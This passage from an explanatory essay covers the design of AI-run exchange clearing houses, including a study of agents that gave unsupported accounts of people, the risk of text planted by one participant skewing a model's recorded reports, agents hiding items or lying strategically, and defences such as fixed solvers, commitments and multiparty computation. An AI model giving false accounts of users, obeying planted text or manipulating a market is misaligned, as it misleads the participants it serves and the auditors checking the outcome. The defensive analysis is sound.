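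None of the users tried to deceive the coordinator, so the study doesn't show whether it could resist manipulation. It does show that agents can give false accounts of people without being told to deceive. In the shared bookings, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included at least one claim about a person that the agent's information didn't support. Claude Opus 5, which also ran some of these teams, identified the claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments. A clearing model that made such a mistake could give Nora a false account of Omar's wishes without intending to favour anyone.

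The coordinator's 64% also leaves plenty of room for improvement. The researchers found the best plan with a program that compared all possible combinations and had a numerical value for each job, while the coordinator had to judge importance from what users wrote about deadlines and consequences. This suggests using a model to interpret what people write and a solver to make the plan.

### Separating the reports from the decision

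In a divided design, a model would interview participants, record their rankings and pass them to a fixed solver. The solver could also run without the model if participants or their own agents submitted rankings in a standard form.

| | Model decides in conversation | Model collects reports, solver clears | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can persuasive text change the result? | Yes, at any point | Yes, if it makes the model record a false report | No |
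| Do proofs about the rule apply? | No | Yes, if the recorded reports are accurate | Yes |
| Can an outsider repeat the clearing? | Not reliably | Yes, from the recorded reports | Yes |
| Who turns wishes into rankings? | The clearing house's model | The clearing house's model | Participants or their own agents |
| Can the operator secretly favour someone? | Yes | Yes, by altering reports | Yes, by altering reports |

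A model that collects reports should handle each participant in a separate conversation, so that text planted by one can't affect what it records for another. Each participant should also confirm the exact ranking before the solver receives it, although people may approve a ranking that misrepresents their preferences. The model should have no control over the cycle cap, the priority order or how the solver breaks ties.

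Using the solver alone seems better when participants already have capable agents. Those agents can still misunderstand their users, but the operator does not interpret anyone's wishes. If some participants have no agent, a model that helps them fill in the form may be worth the extra risk.

### What outsiders can check afterwards

Anyone with the reports can easily check that a plan is feasible by confirming that each cycle closes, no cycle exceeds the cap, no item appears twice and every recipient accepts the item they would receive.

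Checking that a plan produces as many transplants as possible is harder. The solver can help by publishing a value for each node, like those in the kidney program described earlier. The values must be zero or more, and in every possible cycle they must add up to at least the number of transplants the cycle would produce. Since chosen cycles can't share a node, no plan can produce more transplants than the sum of all the values.

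In the four-pair kidney example, A and B can swap, or B, C and D can form a ring. If B has a value of three and the others have zero, the values in each cycle add up to three, because both cycles include B. That is at least the number of transplants in either cycle. The total for all four pairs is also three, so a plan with three transplants is the best possible.

Sometimes the values can't prove that a plan is the best possible. If any two of three pairs can swap but rings of three aren't allowed, the values add up to at least three, although the best plan serves only two patients. The solver would then also need to supply a record of its search.

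A proof that a plan is the best possible doesn't rule out favouritism, because several plans may be equally good. In the line of seven pairs, hospital H got three or four transplants depending on which pair the clearing house left out. The operator should publish the program and its method of breaking ties in advance, so that an auditor can rerun it and get the same plan.

None of these checks work if the operator has altered the reports. Participants can guard against this by committing to their reports before the clearing. Each agent computes a short code from its report and a secret random number, and publishes the code. The code doesn't reveal the report, but nobody can feasibly find a different report that matches it. To justify the favour to Pia, the operator would have to show an auditor a false report in which Omar ranks his own radio first or Nora ranks the clock first. That report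 wouldn't match the code Omar or Nora had published.

Commitments do not prevent every kind of cheating. The operator could invent participants, though under TTC an invented participant needs an item that somebody wants. Auction designers have also found limits. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an auction that uses cryptography to keep the seller honest and was later extended to markets with several winners. The extension is credible only if the possible groups of winners form a matroid, which means that a smaller group can always add some member of a larger one and still be a possible group of winners.

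Exchange cycles can break this condition. In the four-pair example, the clearing house can serve A and B together, or B, C and D together, but it can't add C or D to the first group. The theorem concerns auctions with payments, so it doesn't prove that commitments would fail in an exchange, but it is a reason not to assume that they would be enough.

### Clearing without seeing the reports

Cryptography can also let a group of computers clear an exchange without any of them seeing the reports. Researchers have developed such methods for kidney exchange, partly because Germany and Brazil prohibit kidney exchange for fear of manipulation, corruption and coercion. Breuer, Meyer and Wetzel (2023), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Approximation of the Kidney Exchange Problem*, point out that an ordinary operator completely controls the computation. Anyone who corrupted the operator could have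 a particular patient prioritized.

In this design, hospitals split each piece of data into random-looking shares and send one share to each of several computers. For example, a hospital could split the number 7 into 25, −40 and 22, which add up to 7 but don't reveal it individually. The computers calculate with the shares, exchange messages that reveal nothing about the patients, and send back shares of the result. Each hospital then learns only about its own pairs' possible partners.

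The strongest settings also prevent the computers from manipulating the result. One such setting works as long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the computers. In this setting, the program took less than 12 seconds for 40 pairs. *SPIKE* (Birka, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) used a different method and took just under four minutes for 40 pairs with two-way swaps.

The program of Breuer and colleagues saves time by repeatedly picking the highest-scoring cycle of two or three pairs. In the worst case this achieves only a third of the best possible score, but it averaged about 80% on data from a US exchange. The difference in transplants became very small when unmatched pairs could try again in later rounds. But a shortcut like this may let participants gain by lying in cases where an exact solver would not.

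Rival AI providers could use the same approach by each running one of the computers. With three providers, no single one could read the reports or change the plan. An agent would also find it harder to work out which items to hide, because it couldn't see the rest of the pool. But it could still hide items it can trade in-house, since that requires no knowledge of other participants. It could also still reject a plan after seeing it.

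### When a new model changes the rule

An operator might follow its rule within each round but change the rule between rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, found that releasing a new AI model can influence which rule is chosen even if nobody uses the model. They call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

In their example, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the rules that give the fairest result. At first Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a new model that both may use. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither uses the new model. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

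Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 such comparisons, using records of simulated games among 13 language models. New models often helped one side and hurt the other, and in some settings about three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples. Letting the regulator ban one model made Poisoned Apples more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, their rate rose from 25% to 41%.

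All the games had two players, and none involved exchange cycles. Still, something similar could happen in a capped exchange if a company released a model good at finding profitable lies. The operator might switch to a rule that made those lies useless but also happened to favour the company's customers. An AI operator that chose a new rule each round would give companies more chances to do this than one that kept the same rule for a year. Under uncapped TTC with one item each, a model that is better at lying gives the operator no reason to change the rule.
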